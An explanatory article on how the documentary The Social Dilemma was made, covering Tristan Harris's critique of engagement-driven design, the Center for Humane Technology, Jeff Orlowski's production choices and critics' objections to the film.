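# The Making of The Social Dilemma: Jeff Orlowski, Tristan Harris and the Center for Humane Technology

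## How a critique of attention-seeking design became a film project

*The Social Dilemma* is a 2020 film, part documentary and part scripted drama, which argues that social media companies harm users and society by designing their products to capture attention. Jeff Orlowski directed it for his production company, Exposure Labs, and Netflix released it on 9 September 2020. Its main interviewee is Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who had been making versions of the film's argument since 2013.

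### How advertising rewards attention

Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Instagram built their businesses on free services funded by advertisers. The longer people look at the screen, the more advertisements a company can show them. Harris told PBS News Hour in January 2017 that such companies "make more money the more time people spend". Time on the product also gives the company data. Each click or share helps it predict what that person will respond to and choose which post and advertisement to show next.

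A company in this position has good reason to measure how long people stay and how often they return, and to test changes and keep the ones that raise those figures. This is called engagement optimisation. Much of it relies on machine learning, software that finds patterns in past behaviour, to rank posts or videos by how likely they are to hold each user's attention. This can happen without anyone intending harm. In Mizuho's *Speaker Series with Jeff Orlowski, Award-Winning Filmmaker and Founder of Exposure Labs* (2021), Orlowski said that engineers took longer use as a sign that people liked the product. The time people spent was also easy to measure and made money for the company.

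Infinite scroll is a simple example. Readers who reached the bottom of a web page used to have to click for the next one, which gave them a chance to stop. With infinite scroll, new posts load before they get there. Orlowski credits the invention to Aza Raskin, a designer who later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) with Harris. Both Harris and Orlowski compare it to an experiment in which people ate from soup bowls that secretly refilled. The diners ate 73 percent more than people with ordinary bowls, according to getAbstract's *The Binge Breaker*, the text of Bianca Bosker's 2016 Atlantic profile of Harris. The experiment did not test scrolling, so applying its result there is an inference. Harris also granted in a podcast interview, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), that infinite scroll is useful because it lets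 people see more news in less time.

The companies and their advisers disputed the account early on. A Facebook spokesperson told Bosker that the company maximised the quality of the experience, not the time people spent, and surveyed users daily to check. Nir Eyal, a consultant who wrote a book on habit-forming products, told her that giving up these techniques would mean giving up products that are fun to use. Facebook's surveys may well catch some of what users regret, but they don't change how the company makes money. Eyal's objection is harder to answer. Time spent alone doesn't show whether people enjoy a product or wish they could put it down, so Harris needs evidence of regret or harm as well as use.

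### From a slide deck to the Center for Humane Technology

Harris had worked in the industry he criticised. He studied computer science at Stanford and took a class at the Persuasive Technology Lab, where the psychologist B. J. Fogg taught students how software can change behaviour. His project partner there, Mike Krieger, later co-founded Instagram. Harris then started Apture, a company that added explanatory pop-ups to publishers' web pages. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford, Harris (2017) recalled that he recruited staff by promising to help people learn, and sold the product to The Economist by promising that readers would stay longer. Google bought Apture in 2011, and Harris joined the Gmail team.

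In 2013 Harris made a slide deck called *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention*. The psychologist Paul Marsden later posted a transcript under the title *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing*. In the deck, Harris lists five human weaknesses that products can exploit: people misjudge how much time a click will take, keep checking when rewards arrive unpredictably (as at a slot machine), fear missing something, act without thinking when nothing slows them down, and choose badly under stress. He made modest requests of Google: hold back non-urgent notifications, deliver others in batches, and set up a design ethics team similar to the team that had standardised the look of its products.

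Harris's deck hardly mentioned advertising. He told his colleagues that Google had "fortunate incentives", because a search engine does well by answering people and letting them get on with their lives. He worried that one careless default, such as a buzz for every email, would interrupt a billion people, but he didn't accuse the Gmail team of trying to addict anyone. Still, the deck contained an early form of the later argument that successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses, so no company can stop without losing ground.

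Harris sent the slides to about ten people. According to Bosker, they reached more than 5,000 employees, including Larry Page, then chief executive. *Impact and Story*, the Center for Humane Technology's own history, describes Harris as already working as a design ethicist when he made the slides. Harris says he was about to leave and half expected the slides to get him fired, but was given the role because an executive saw them. Bosker also puts the slides before the role, and that order is preferable.

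He spent about three years in the post, studying what it would mean to persuade people ethically, but product plans changed little. Chris Messina, then a designer at Google, told Bosker that people nodded and went back to work. Harris later wrote in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee that he had failed because companies "don't have the right incentive to change". On this view, Google's incentives were part of the problem, and better design advice would not be enough.

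Bosker reported in November 2016 that Harris had left Google the previous December, but a biography of Harris published by Deutsche Telekom gives the year as 2016. December 2015 is more likely to be right, since Bosker was writing within a year of the event.

Outside Google, Harris campaigned under the name Time Well Spent for products that serve users' own aims instead of maximising time on screen. In late 2016 he was the campaign's only employee and funded it himself. He wanted a "Hippocratic oath" for software designers, new measures of success, and a certification for apps like the one for organic food. He also floated the idea of a version of Facebook that charged $7 a month and so didn't depend on holding users' attention.

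Harris had expanded his claim considerably by his Stanford talk on 1 November 2017, given as Facebook, Google and Twitter were testifying to Congress about Russian use of their platforms in the 2016 election. He now described recommendation systems as a "runaway AI" that people had pointed at the human mind and set to win attention. Because he believed no company would act against its own business model, he looked to governments and to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Samsung, whose devices stand between apps and users and could limit what apps can do.

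CHT followed within months. Quartz reported its launch on 4 February 2018. According to Entrepreneur, the centre's website described organising "since 2014", which must refer to earlier work, because Harris was still at Google then. InfluenceWatch dates the centre's tax exemption to 1 June 2018. CHT now names Harris, Raskin and Randima Fernando as its founders, but at the launch Associations Now (2018) described a larger group of cofounders with ties to Facebook, Google, Mozilla and NVIDIA.

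The first campaign concerned children. In Common Sense Media's *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* (2018), the two organisations called for less intrusive and less addictive products, ethical design standards, and regulation of companies that use manipulative practices. CHT also planned to lobby for a Senate bill to fund research on technology and children's health.

A year later Harris had moved further from his original argument. "This isn't about addiction, it's not about time," he told SHOOTonline in 2019. He now spoke of "human downgrading", his term for linked harms including shorter attention spans, outrage, polarisation and the loss of a shared idea of what is true. On 25 June he testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, recorded in *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019), and asked for fiduciary law, which obliges lawyers to act in their clients' interests,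 to cover the platforms.

The claim grew faster than the evidence for it. Anyone at Google could test the deck's complaint about interruptions against their own phone, but showing that feeds cause depression or political division requires studies that separate the effect of the feeds from everything else that changed in the same years. In his written testimony, Harris cites a 170 percent rise in severe depressive symptoms among teenage girls between 2010 and 2017, but the rise alone doesn't show what caused it.

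### A climate filmmaker hears the argument

Orlowski was at Stanford from 2002 to 2007 and nearly went into technology. He worked as a campus representative for Apple and built a web design company with friends. In his final year he joined the photographer James Balog's project to record retreating glaciers with time-lapse cameras, and the work became his first feature, *Chasing Ice* (2012). In the summer of 2008 he and a colleague camped beside a glacier and filmed it around the clock until a piece about the size of lower Manhattan broke away. He founded Exposure Labs in 2009. *Chasing Coral*, on the decline of coral reefs, came out in 2017.

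That same year Orlowski began to hear from Harris, whom he knew from college, that something was wrong with how social media worked. The idea made no sense to him at first. "All of our friends work there," he recalled thinking in the Mizuho interview. "These are awesome companies." He was a heavy Facebook user, and the leap from an app on his phone to a threat to civilisation seemed huge. Orlowski told Brown, in *'Social Dilemma:' Netflix film director explains hidden cost of social media*, that he had never heard any critique of social media before. Critiques were not rare by then, as Harris had already appeared in The Atlantic and on two national television programmes, but little of this seems to have reached Orlowski's circle.

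Orlowski took the claims to Jeff Seibert, a close friend from Stanford who had been a product executive at Twitter. He told The Almanac that he asked Seibert for "a fact check" on whether Harris was right. Seibert was doubtful at first, but agreed more the longer he thought about it, and then had more to tell. The check was sensible but limited, because a former Twitter product executive can say whether companies pursue engagement in the way Harris describes, but has no special knowledge of whether the result is depression or polarisation. Seibert was also a friend who later appeared in the film, and the story comes from Orlowski, who told it three years afterwards.

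The argument made sense to Orlowski because it resembled the subject he already knew. He told The Almanac that people discovered oil and could suddenly travel farther and fly, but saw the consequences only years later, when an enormously profitable industry depended on carrying on. He saw the same story in social media. Harris made a similar comparison in the Stanford talk, saying that coal had brought prosperity and polluted the air, and that the attention economy was polluting people's "inner environment". He later took up the phrase "climate change of culture", which the film's admirers often credit to him. In his 2019 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, he credited it to the Republican pollster Frank Luntz.

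Orlowski had a more personal reason to listen. While showing his climate films around the United States, he kept meeting people who denied the science and had, as he put it, completely different facts. Harris suggested that this was because feeds and search suggestions give each person different information. If Harris was right, social media was hindering what Orlowski had tried to do with his earlier films. This can only be part of the explanation, though, because organised climate denial is older than personalised feeds.

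The comparison is quite good on incentives. In both cases a company earns money from an activity whose harms fall partly on other people, and one person changes little by abstaining. A teenager who deletes Instagram may simply lose touch with classmates who stay on it. Harris made a similar argument when Robert Wiblin, who trained in economics, asked him what market failure could make a freely chosen product harmful. Harris said that attention and shared information are a kind of commons that each company gradually pollutes.

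The comparison is much weaker as a claim about evidence. Harris often recalls that scientists once studied dying reefs, melting glaciers and ocean acidification separately, before anyone saw a common driver. But carbon dioxide has a known physical effect, and instruments can measure both the gas and the warming. Lost trust and shortened attention spans have no comparable measure, and researchers still dispute how much of either to blame on social media. Harris advised Wiblin to "zoom out and blur your eyes" and look at the broad direction, without arguing over one app's addiction score in one month. Climate scientists, by contrast, reached their unified account through detailed measurement.

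The remedies also differ in speed. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, while a company can rewrite a ranking system in weeks, and Harris himself says that YouTube reduced some of its worst effects within about two years. Orlowski is hopeful because engineers wrote the code and could write it differently. The analogy also obscures the user's role. Drivers are the oil company's customers, but Facebook's customers are advertisers, and Orlowski came to think of users as the oil.

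Sources differ on when the film project began. "We started this in 2017," Orlowski said in The Moveable Fest's *Jeff Orlowski on How Society Got Too Entangled*, adding that he spent a few months talking with Harris about what a film might look like. Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* dates the start of his collaboration with Harris and CHT to 2018. Harris estimated in December 2020 that the film took three to four years, which favours Orlowski's date.

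Both dates can be correct if they refer to different things. CHT launched in February 2018, so Orlowski could not have worked with it under that name before then. Most likely the two men began talking in 2017, and Orlowski began working with the new organisation in 2018. This fits Brown's statement, written shortly before the Netflix release, that Orlowski had spent the past two years speaking with executives and experts. Neither Orlowski nor CHT gives a month.

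## Finding insiders, paying for the film and dividing the work

Orlowski started with one committed critic and a few college friends, but he needed people who had built the products and would say so on camera. The team filmed in 2018 and 2019, according to The Social Dilemma's *FAQ*. TheWrap's *'The Social Dilemma' Director on the 'Underlying Question'* reports that they followed Harris around for the first year or so.

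### How one interview led to the next

The team found its first interviewees through Stanford friendships and Harris's network, then asked each person who else they knew and who would speak on the record. Orlowski told The Almanac that they also did anonymous and background interviews, which they couldn't use in the film but which informed their thinking and led them to other executives. Each person who agreed to take part also made it easier to recruit the next, because Orlowski could tell hesitant executives who had already joined, and joining a dozen named colleagues is less risky than speaking first.

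The team also looked for leads in the press. After Bailey Richardson, an early Instagram employee, appeared in an article about deleting her Instagram account, "we hunted her down," Orlowski said.

Orlowski told The Moveable Fest that finding insiders who would talk was one of the hardest parts of the early work. Larissa Rhodes, the film's producer, told TheWrap that some people were reluctant to discuss their work on camera, but "tons of people" were eager to do so. In Science & Film's *Unwitting Victims*, an interview at the Sundance premiere, Orlowski said it was hard to come out against a company you had worked at and perhaps still loved. He also mentioned the pay, which gives current employees a good reason to keep quiet.

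Orlowski also kept the production quiet because he feared leaks from a project about such prominent companies. This was reasonable, but it gave critics outside the network little chance of hearing about the film and offering to take part. Even so, the list of interviewees kept growing, and Orlowski thought the team could have filled six to eight hours. Early on, they discussed making a series.

Social scientists call this method snowball sampling. It works well for reaching people who are hard to find, but it is a poor guide to how common their views are, because people tend to recommend others who agree with them. Orlowski told Mizuho that his subjects "were drawing a thesis" that polarisation, viral misinformation and teenage self-harm all came from the same source. Harris already held that view and had helped to find the subjects, so their agreement is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

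Their accounts of how particular companies worked are more useful. After talking with Twitter and Facebook executives, Orlowski believed that a company about to miss its quarterly target could simply increase its advertising revenue. People who had run those businesses were well placed to know this.

### What Shoshana Zuboff added

One of the interviews that influenced Orlowski most was with Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School who had never worked at a platform. She wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. "Surveillance capitalism" is her term for companies recording what people do online, often without their knowledge, and turning the data into a commercial product.

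Zuboff argued that the platforms now treat people the way industrial capitalism treated nature, as raw material to extract. The comparison "completely shook" Orlowski, he told The Moveable Fest, and gave him the idea that users are the oil.

Harris had begun with attention, complaining that products interrupt people or hold them for longer than they would choose. Zuboff's argument also covered brief visits, which she said matter because the company gains data from them.

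The comparison with raw materials has limits, because burning oil uses it up, while a company can copy data about a person and leave that person just as they were. Any harm has to come from what the company does next, such as invading the person's privacy or manipulating them, and each of these needs its own evidence. The film's makers claim in their FAQ that data and prediction give "the highest bidder the ability to influence us at scale". But success at finding the people most likely to buy something doesn't prove an ability to change what they want.

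Facebook responded to this part of the film by saying that it doesn't sell anyone's information, and that its reports tell advertisers what kinds of people saw an advertisement but don't name them. This corrects a common misunderstanding, but it doesn't refute Zuboff's argument, because a company can sell access to the people most likely to respond without telling the advertiser who they are.

### Who made the film and who paid for it

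Exposure Labs made the film with two other production companies, Argent Pictures and The Space Program. Rhodes, who was also Exposure Labs' director of creative development, produced it. Orlowski wrote it with Vickie Curtis and Davis Coombe, who also edited it. Rhodes, Curtis and Coombe had all worked on *Chasing Coral*, according to What (Not) to Doc's *2020 Sundance Docs in Focus*, which gives the fullest list of credits.

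Part of the money came through Catalyst, the Sundance Institute's financing arm, which introduces filmmakers to investors. The project took part in the 2018 Catalyst Forum, where about 35 prospective financiers could meet the teams behind 12 films, according to Sundance Institute's *2018 Catalyst Forum*. Orlowski said that "a number of people" from the Catalyst community helped to fund his film, and Sundance Institute's *Catalyst* lists it among the projects the programme has supported. Neither gives an amount.

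Executive producer credits often go to people who put up or raise money. The film's executive producers came largely from philanthropy and earlier issue films. Laurie David had worked on *An Inconvenient Truth*, and David and Linda Cornfield had backed both of Orlowski's climate films. Heather Reisman founded the Canadian bookseller Indigo. Ryan and Jill Ahrens and Ben Renzo ran Argent Pictures. Lynda Weinman and Bruce Heavin founded Lynda.com, a software training site that LinkedIn bought.

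Science & Film asked Orlowski whether he had taken money from technology or social media companies. He replied that the team had raised its money "completely independently" and had turned down offers he thought might be questionable, but he didn't say who had made them. Weinman and Heavin are a minor complication, since they had sold their company to LinkedIn, a social network. But their company was a training business, and LinkedIn is not one of the film's main targets.

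Pixel Envy's *'The Social Dilemma' Dilemma* quotes Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt as saying that Netflix funded the documentary. This is unlikely, because Orlowski was still closing the deal with Netflix after the finished film had premiered at Sundance.

### How independent the film was of CHT

CHT supplied much of the film's analysis and many of its contacts. Harris, Raskin and Fernando, three of the 21 people listed as subjects in The Social Dilemma's *The Film*, came from CHT. It is less clear whether CHT also helped make the film, partly because its own descriptions of its role vary.

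On the day Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin (2020) called it "a new documentary" in *Spotlight*, a note to their podcast, and said they hoped it would be a catalyst. They claimed no part in making it. A year later, the Center for Humane Technology said in *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021) that the film had "featured" the organisation.

Other descriptions go further. Center for Humane Technology's account of the film's influence, which runs to 2025, describes a "collaboration" with Orlowski "to craft a docudrama". An undated staff biography, Center for Humane Technology's *Aza Raskin*, calls Raskin "an architect and subject" of the film. The notes to a September 2026 podcast episode, Utopias' *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?*, use almost the same words, so they probably draw on the biography and add no separate evidence. Masters of Scale's *Aza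 Raskin* says only that he "consulted on" the film.

"Consulted" fits the credits best. Neither CHT nor any of its three founders appears among the writers, executive producers or co-executive producers that What (Not) to Doc lists, and "architect" is not a standard film credit. Raskin most likely advised on the ideas and perhaps on how to present them. But credits often leave out informal advice, so they can't show how much of his advice the writers took.

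A review on communist.red says that CHT "bankrolled" the film, but gives no source. Orlowski's account of the fundraising contradicts this, and nothing in the credits or the makers' interviews suggests that CHT paid for the production or could approve the edit. Orlowski told Science & Film that he had final cut, meaning the right to decide the finished version. He described "countless debates" over the film's points with his editors, writers, producers and executive producers. He said this at the premiere, when he had good reason to stress his independence, so a contract or financial accounts would be better evidence.

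According to the impact report for The Social Dilemma, which covers September 2020 to January 2021, the film helped CHT reach new audiences and "unlock new funding". CHT therefore had a stake in the film's success, but this doesn't mean it controlled the content.

Orlowski seems to have had legal and financial independence but much less intellectual distance from his subjects. Harris had given him the argument and many of his interviewees, and became the film's central figure. Orlowski was also open to persuasion by the people he interviewed. Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetisation, says in the film that he fears civil war. Orlowski told WBUR's *'The Social Dilemma' Director Says The Internet Is Undermining Democracy* that he doubted this at first, but could picture it after working on the edit with the idea in mind. He mentioned no new evidence for changing his view. An editor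 who spends months with one set of interviews may well come to find them more convincing, which is a good reason to include someone who disagrees.

### Why the makers chose former employees

The makers relied on people who had worked at the companies. Orlowski told WBUR that engineers could explain how they designed the code and executives could explain the business model, which gave the argument "credibility and validation". According to the FAQ, the team wanted people who had helped to create the problem to explain its root causes. When someone like Justin Rosenstein, who led the team that built Facebook's like button, criticises his own work, viewers can't easily dismiss him as an outsider who doesn't understand it.

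Ten of the 21 listed subjects had worked at Google, Facebook, Twitter or Instagram. This background qualified them to describe how the companies worked but not to say what caused depression or polarisation, a limit that also applied to Seibert's fact check. By then, some also had a professional stake in the critique. Harris ran an organisation devoted to it, and Joe Toscano, a former design consultant at Google, had written a book about it. Kendall was chief executive of Moment, an app for people trying to use their phones less. Confessing to past mistakes had become part of their work, though this doesn't make their accounts false.

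### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook was the only company discussed in the film to respond publicly, according to TheWrap. On 2 October 2020 it published a seven-point document, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong*, in which it called the film sensational. It complained that the makers had included no current employees and no experts who took a different view, and had relied on people "who haven't been on the inside for many years".

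The point about time is fair, because Harris had left Google nearly five years before the Netflix release, and former staff can't report from experience on what a company changed after they left. Facebook gave the example of a 2018 change to its News Feed, which favoured posts that prompt conversation over viral videos. It says people then spent 50 million fewer hours a day on the site. It also said its News Feed teams had no incentive to build features that increase time spent.

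Divided among the 1.7 billion regular users that Orlowski's interviewer at Mizuho attributed to Facebook, the figure comes to only about two minutes each per day. The change shows that Facebook was willing to give up some viewing time for another goal, but the company may still have been trying to keep people engaged, since posts that prompt conversation may also bring them back.

Facebook's complaint about current employees is weaker. Facebook didn't say in its document that it had offered anyone for interview, and an employee who spoke without permission would have risked their job. But the makers could have asked their interviewees about the changes Facebook reported, even without a current employee on screen.

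The absence of experts who disagreed is the more serious fault, and some of Facebook's own critics noticed it too. Pranav Malhotra's review for Slate, which Portside republished as *The Social Dilemma Fails to Tackle the Real Issues in Tech*, cites Sonia Livingstone, a researcher on children and digital media. She points out that economic inequality and climate change may also make young people anxious. In their FAQ, the makers reply to a general charge of negativity by saying that for years the public had heard only the positive side, from the platforms. That may justify the film's emphasis, but it doesn't answer Livingstone, an independent researcher who questions what is causing the harm.

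### The people the film left out

Malhotra objected mainly that the film focused on people who had helped cause the problem and passed over those who had warned about it. He borrowed the writer Maria Farrell's phrase "prodigal tech bros" for insiders who are easily forgiven and crowd out digital rights activists. He said the film could have included the scholars Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and Siva Vaidhyanathan.

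Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser and a partner in the film's campaign, made a similar complaint on Twitter. Built In quotes its reference to "glaring omissions", including women and people of colour who had led thinking on the subject. Ivana Bartoletti, the founder of a network for women in AI, asked where the women were in *Where Are The Women In Netflix's The Social Dilemma?*

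This is too strong as a description of the cast. Eight of the 21 listed subjects are women. Seven of the 21 are outside researchers or specialists: Zuboff, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, the legal scholar Rashida Richardson, the human rights researcher Cynthia Wong, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the addiction doctor Anna Lembke and the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta. A review from Santa Clara University also notes that the film includes researchers and long-standing critics. These counts don't reflect screen time, however, and Harris gets a great deal of it.

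Malhotra's argument is stronger about the film's explanation of the problem. He wrote that inequality affects who gets to make design decisions. Black women had warned about online abuse for years, and companies with more diverse staff might have listened sooner and been less surprised by hate speech. If so, part of the problem is who works at these companies, and a new business model alone wouldn't fix it. Former employees who say nobody could have foreseen the harm are poorly placed to make this point.

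The human rights lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow raised related objections on a panel with Orlowski at CPH:DOX, a documentary festival in Copenhagen. Screen Daily reports that she found the film centred on Silicon Valley and "a very white and privileged perspective". She said it left out online harassment and governments that use platforms against human rights movements, and gave too little space to how social media had helped Black Lives Matter and Nigeria's #EndSARS protests.

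Orlowski accepted that he had made a film from "an insider's perspective" and said that other documentaries covered more of the subject. He added that he would have drawn on Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about bias in search engines, if he had known of it. This was a significant book to miss because his film discusses search suggestions. A director who finds his experts mainly through people in the industry can be expected to miss work like this.

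People harmed by social media were also largely missing from the film. Its list of subjects identifies everyone by profession, and it shows harm mainly through a fictional family. Lembke's children do appear. Orlowski told The Moveable Fest in September 2020 that he wished he had talked to more young people.

The makers at first left this to the campaign that accompanied the film. In their FAQ, they concede that "we can't rely on the people who created the problem" to solve it, and promise that the campaign will "pass the mic" to activists, organisations and survivors. But many people would watch the film on Netflix and never encounter the campaign. By November 2021, according to the Center for Humane Technology, Orlowski and Rhodes were saying that if they were making the film then, they would put a wider range of researchers, activists and people directly harmed on screen alongside the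 insiders.

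## Combining interviews with a scripted family drama

Orlowski made his climate films by filming ice or coral as it changed. A ranking system does its calculations in a data centre, and footage of the building wouldn't show viewers why one post appears above another. The harm was also hard to film. "You can't point your camera at all of humanity," Vickie Curtis, one of the film's writers, told TheWrap.

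John Behrens, who filmed the team's many interviews, told Morris (2021) in *Behrens, Pope on Lensing the Emmy-Nominated Doc 'The Social Dilemma'* that he worked on the project for almost two years and trained six to eight cameras on a single speaker. Still, the film consisted mostly of people sitting in chairs. Curtis said at a Connecticut College event that it is hard to just sit and watch people talk, even when everything they say is compelling.

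### Why the makers added actors

One option, which the team had discussed early on, was a series with six to eight hours of material. It would have left room for more researchers and for people harmed by social media. Orlowski's account of the test screenings suggests why a series lost its appeal. He told Mizuho that the material was "really, really dense" and that people tire of experts talking without a break, whether for an hour and a half or for ten hours.

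The makers also wanted to reach people with no particular interest in technology. According to the Center for Humane Technology, Orlowski and Rhodes framed the film around a family to reach the broadest possible audience. A single 94-minute film suits that aim better than a series because viewers who aren't yet interested have less to watch.

Orlowski wanted a separate story that would run alongside the interviews and give viewers a picture of an algorithm, rather than ordinary re-enactments, in which actors perform what an interviewee describes. His model was *The Big Short*, Adam McKay's film about the financial crisis, which interrupts its drama so that someone can explain a financial product to the camera. Orlowski wanted to do the reverse and interrupt a documentary with drama, which he called "a big gamble".

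Curtis recalled in CC Magazine's *The Social Dilemma* (2021) that Orlowski's original idea was to personify the algorithm, and that the writers then developed Ben and his family to show what it did to people. That order may be why the family scenes are weaker than the algorithm scenes. The reviewer for Seven Days found the scenes with the algorithm "amusingly surreal" but the family drama "tacked-on", and preferred the experts.

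### Ben, his family and the three figures

Skyler Gisondo plays Ben, a high-school student who can't leave his phone alone. His 11-year-old sister, Isla, already has one. Another sister, Cassandra, has no phone and warns the others about theirs. According to the film's FAQ, Isla's story is about mental health and Ben's is about political polarisation, while the family as a whole struggles to connect.

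In the transcript published by Scraps from the Loft (2020), Ben's mother promises to pay for a new phone screen if he can go a week without the phone. When he stops responding, three men in a control room, all played by Vincent Kartheiser, try to get him back. One stands for engagement and tries to keep Ben scrolling, another stands for growth and tries to bring him back and connect him with more people, and the third sells advertisements. They work on a virtual copy of Ben's body that represents all the data the platform holds about him.

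The men switch to "resurrection mode" and compare Ben with 13,694 people in his area who behave as he does. They calculate a 62.3 percent chance that political videos will hold him in the long term, which they think is too low to try those first. Ben used to love Ana's posts. A notification about her and her new friend has a 92.3 percent chance of bringing him back, and he picks up the phone.

Orlowski seems to have drawn on his own life here. He told WNYC, the New York public radio station, that when he cut down on social media, Facebook sent him emails, then photographs and text messages, including a picture of a former partner. He said the companies call this "resurrection".

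Once Ben is back, the men feed him videos from the Extreme Center, an invented political movement. He skips soccer practice and barely hears a girl he likes when she invites him for a snack. He ends up at a rally, where Cassandra calls out for him as police break it up. Because the movement has no recognisable policies, the film avoids taking sides, but it is also hard to see what attracts Ben to it.

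### Writing the drama while editing the interviews

Orlowski told The Moveable Fest that combining the interviews with the family drama was one of the most difficult things the team had ever done. They were still learning about the subject as they wrote. A new interview could change the order of the argument in the edit, and the writers then had to move or rewrite the family scenes to fit. It helped that Davis Coombe was both an editor and a writer on the film.

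Once the team had a draft script, a storyboard artist sketched all the acted scenes, and the team cut the drawings into the documentary so they could watch the whole film before shooting those scenes. Moving or discarding a drawing is much cheaper than bringing back a cast and crew to reshoot a scene. Orlowski said the rough version gave them confidence that they could make the film work, though they kept changing the script up to and during the shoot.

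The crew also worked from the drawings. Jonathan Pope, who filmed the acted scenes, told Morris that before he joined he received a full cut containing Behrens's footage and the storyboards. The team asked him for a distinct look, so that viewers would always know which half of the film they were watching. Behrens had used ordinary spherical lenses, so Pope chose anamorphic ones, which squeeze a wide view onto the camera's sensor and are common in feature films. The two men didn't meet until the Sundance premiere.

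Pope shot in Colorado while the production designer prepared the control room in Los Angeles. The crew used a motion-control rig to put three Kartheisers in one moving shot. The rig repeats a camera movement exactly, so editors can combine several takes. The crew had planned to play Kartheiser a timing track so he could answer himself on cue, but he did it from memory. Pope started with eight programmable light tubes for the flashing wall behind him, but it took about forty.

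Although a storyboard cut is a good test of whether a film holds together, it can't reliably show whether viewers will understand an algorithm accurately, because the people watching the drawings already know what the three men represent. To find out, the makers would have had to ask newcomers afterwards who they thought the men were.

### From Tim Kendall's phone to a smashed container

The family's story includes a Kitchen Safe, a plastic container with a lid that stays locked until a timer runs out. Orlowski told The Moveable Fest that the idea came from Tim Kendall, Facebook's former director of monetisation, who said he used one to keep himself away from his phone. Orlowski found this remarkable in someone who had helped to design Facebook's business. The writers had already added the container to the story when they found footage of it from *Shark Tank*, a television programme on which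 entrepreneurs pitch to investors.

In the finished film, Kendall says that he told himself a thousand times not to take his phone into the bedroom, but took it in anyway. He says that when willpower failed, he tried "brute force". The film cuts to an announcer demonstrating the Kitchen Safe, a locking container, and Ben's family hear him and remember that they own one. Anna Lembke, the addiction doctor, then says that social media is a drug. At dinner, the mother locks the phones in the container for an hour. When one of them chimes, Isla says she is going to get another fork, then smashes the container.

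Ben's phone screen breaks too, a detail taken from an interview. The break sets up most of his story, leading to his mother's offer and his week without the phone.

This is concise screenwriting, but the acted scene goes well beyond Kendall's evidence. He was an adult who chose to lock up his own phone. He also describes typing emails and sometimes looking at Pinterest, the company he was then running, so his story is more about a phone habit than Facebook. The writers invented Isla's outburst. Because it comes straight after Lembke speaks, it can look like an example of what she sees as a doctor, but the only children she discusses in the film are her own, and she describes arguing with them about screen time.

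### How the control room compares with a real system

A typical recommendation system gathers posts it could show a user, and a model estimates how likely that person is to click on each one, comment on it or respond in other ways. The system combines these estimates into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts first.

Suppose a company decides that a comment is worth five clicks. The score for each post is then:

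score = chance of a click + 5 × chance of a comment

If a click counts as 1 point and a comment as 5, a post with a 20 percent chance of a click and a 2 percent chance of a comment scores 0.30. Another, with chances of 10 and 6 percent, scores 0.40 and appears higher in the feed. If the company counted only clicks, the order would be reversed. People choose what to count and how much weight to give it, and the software calculates the scores without understanding what a comment is or intending anyone to write one.

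Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive interviewed in the film, says in the Scraps from the Loft transcript that engineers give the computer a goal and it learns which posts, in which order, keep people on the product longer. Justin Rosenstein, another interviewee, says that even the term "an AI" is a metaphor for rooms full of computers running many programs.

The acted scenes also get a good deal right. Comparing a user with similar people is a standard way to predict behaviour, and such models do produce percentages. The men try several messages before one works, much as automated testing does. Advertisers do bid to show someone an advertisement. Harris defended the three separate aims in OneZero's *'Social Dilemma' Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film* (2020), calling them "really not far from the truth". His example was Facebook's growth team, which built the "people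 you may know" feature to increase the number of friends each user had.

The scenes are misleading about motive. When the growth figure asks the others whether they ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben, both say no. A real system doesn't account for Ben's welfare if its designers left it out of the score, but these men understand the question and don't care. Curtis herself described the algorithm better in CC Magazine, calling it "radically indifferent" and saying it doesn't know it is interacting with people.

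Another weakness of the political story is that the percentages are about whether Ben will respond, but the plot also depends on the videos changing his beliefs and sending him to a rally.

### Does the film turn software into a conspiracy?

Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics Program at Santa Clara University, thought the film's worst choice was to portray software as three men. The film's experts explain that algorithms can do harm without anyone intending it and that they make choices very differently from humans, but the drama shows three caricatured "tech bros" deciding to nudge a boy. Raicu thought some viewers might not realise that the men represented software.

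The technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton compared the film's worldview to a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal. Harris told OneZero that this misrepresented the film, which describes systems that no one fully understands. His interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, asked why the film then showed three men standing there. Harris called this "a fair critique". He pointed out that he was a subject of the film and that the filmmakers had creative control. He said he had understood the men as amoral algorithms, each maximising its own goal.

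His defence of the three aims is sound, but it doesn't answer Raicu's objection, because the film could have kept the aims without portraying them as people who smirk and ignore their consciences.

The makers knew that no such men existed. Orlowski told Mizuho that automated algorithms do this work and that no engineer is trying to figure each person out. He still wanted viewers to pick up their phones afterwards and picture Kartheiser on the other side. He succeeded with at least one viewer, the interviewer from Science & Film, who told him at Sundance that since seeing the film she had been second-guessing her habits and thinking about what was behind them. He was delighted. Raicu worries about the same effect, because a viewer who imagines a man behind the screen may become more careful with the phone and still misunderstand why the feed looks as it does.

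The New Republic's reviewer made almost the opposite complaint, that the fictional algorithm is the film's only villain, which spares the people who built the real ones, including several the film interviews. Both criticisms are fair. The control room makes the software seem malicious and draws attention from the managers who decide what it should maximise. A scene of a product team choosing between two measures of success would have been more accurate and might have answered both critics, though it would probably have been less fun to watch. A Verge review reposted by techyes called the smirking algorithm perhaps "the most fun you'll ever have learning about push notifications".

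Some critics accused the film of using the methods it condemns. Techdirt's *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation* called it one-sided and said it used misinformation to portray social media as having "godlike control" over people. Reason (2020) objected that the film treats nearly everyone as a helpless puppet. The New Republic's reviewer thought it relied on shock and entertainment to attract viewers, much as the platforms do.

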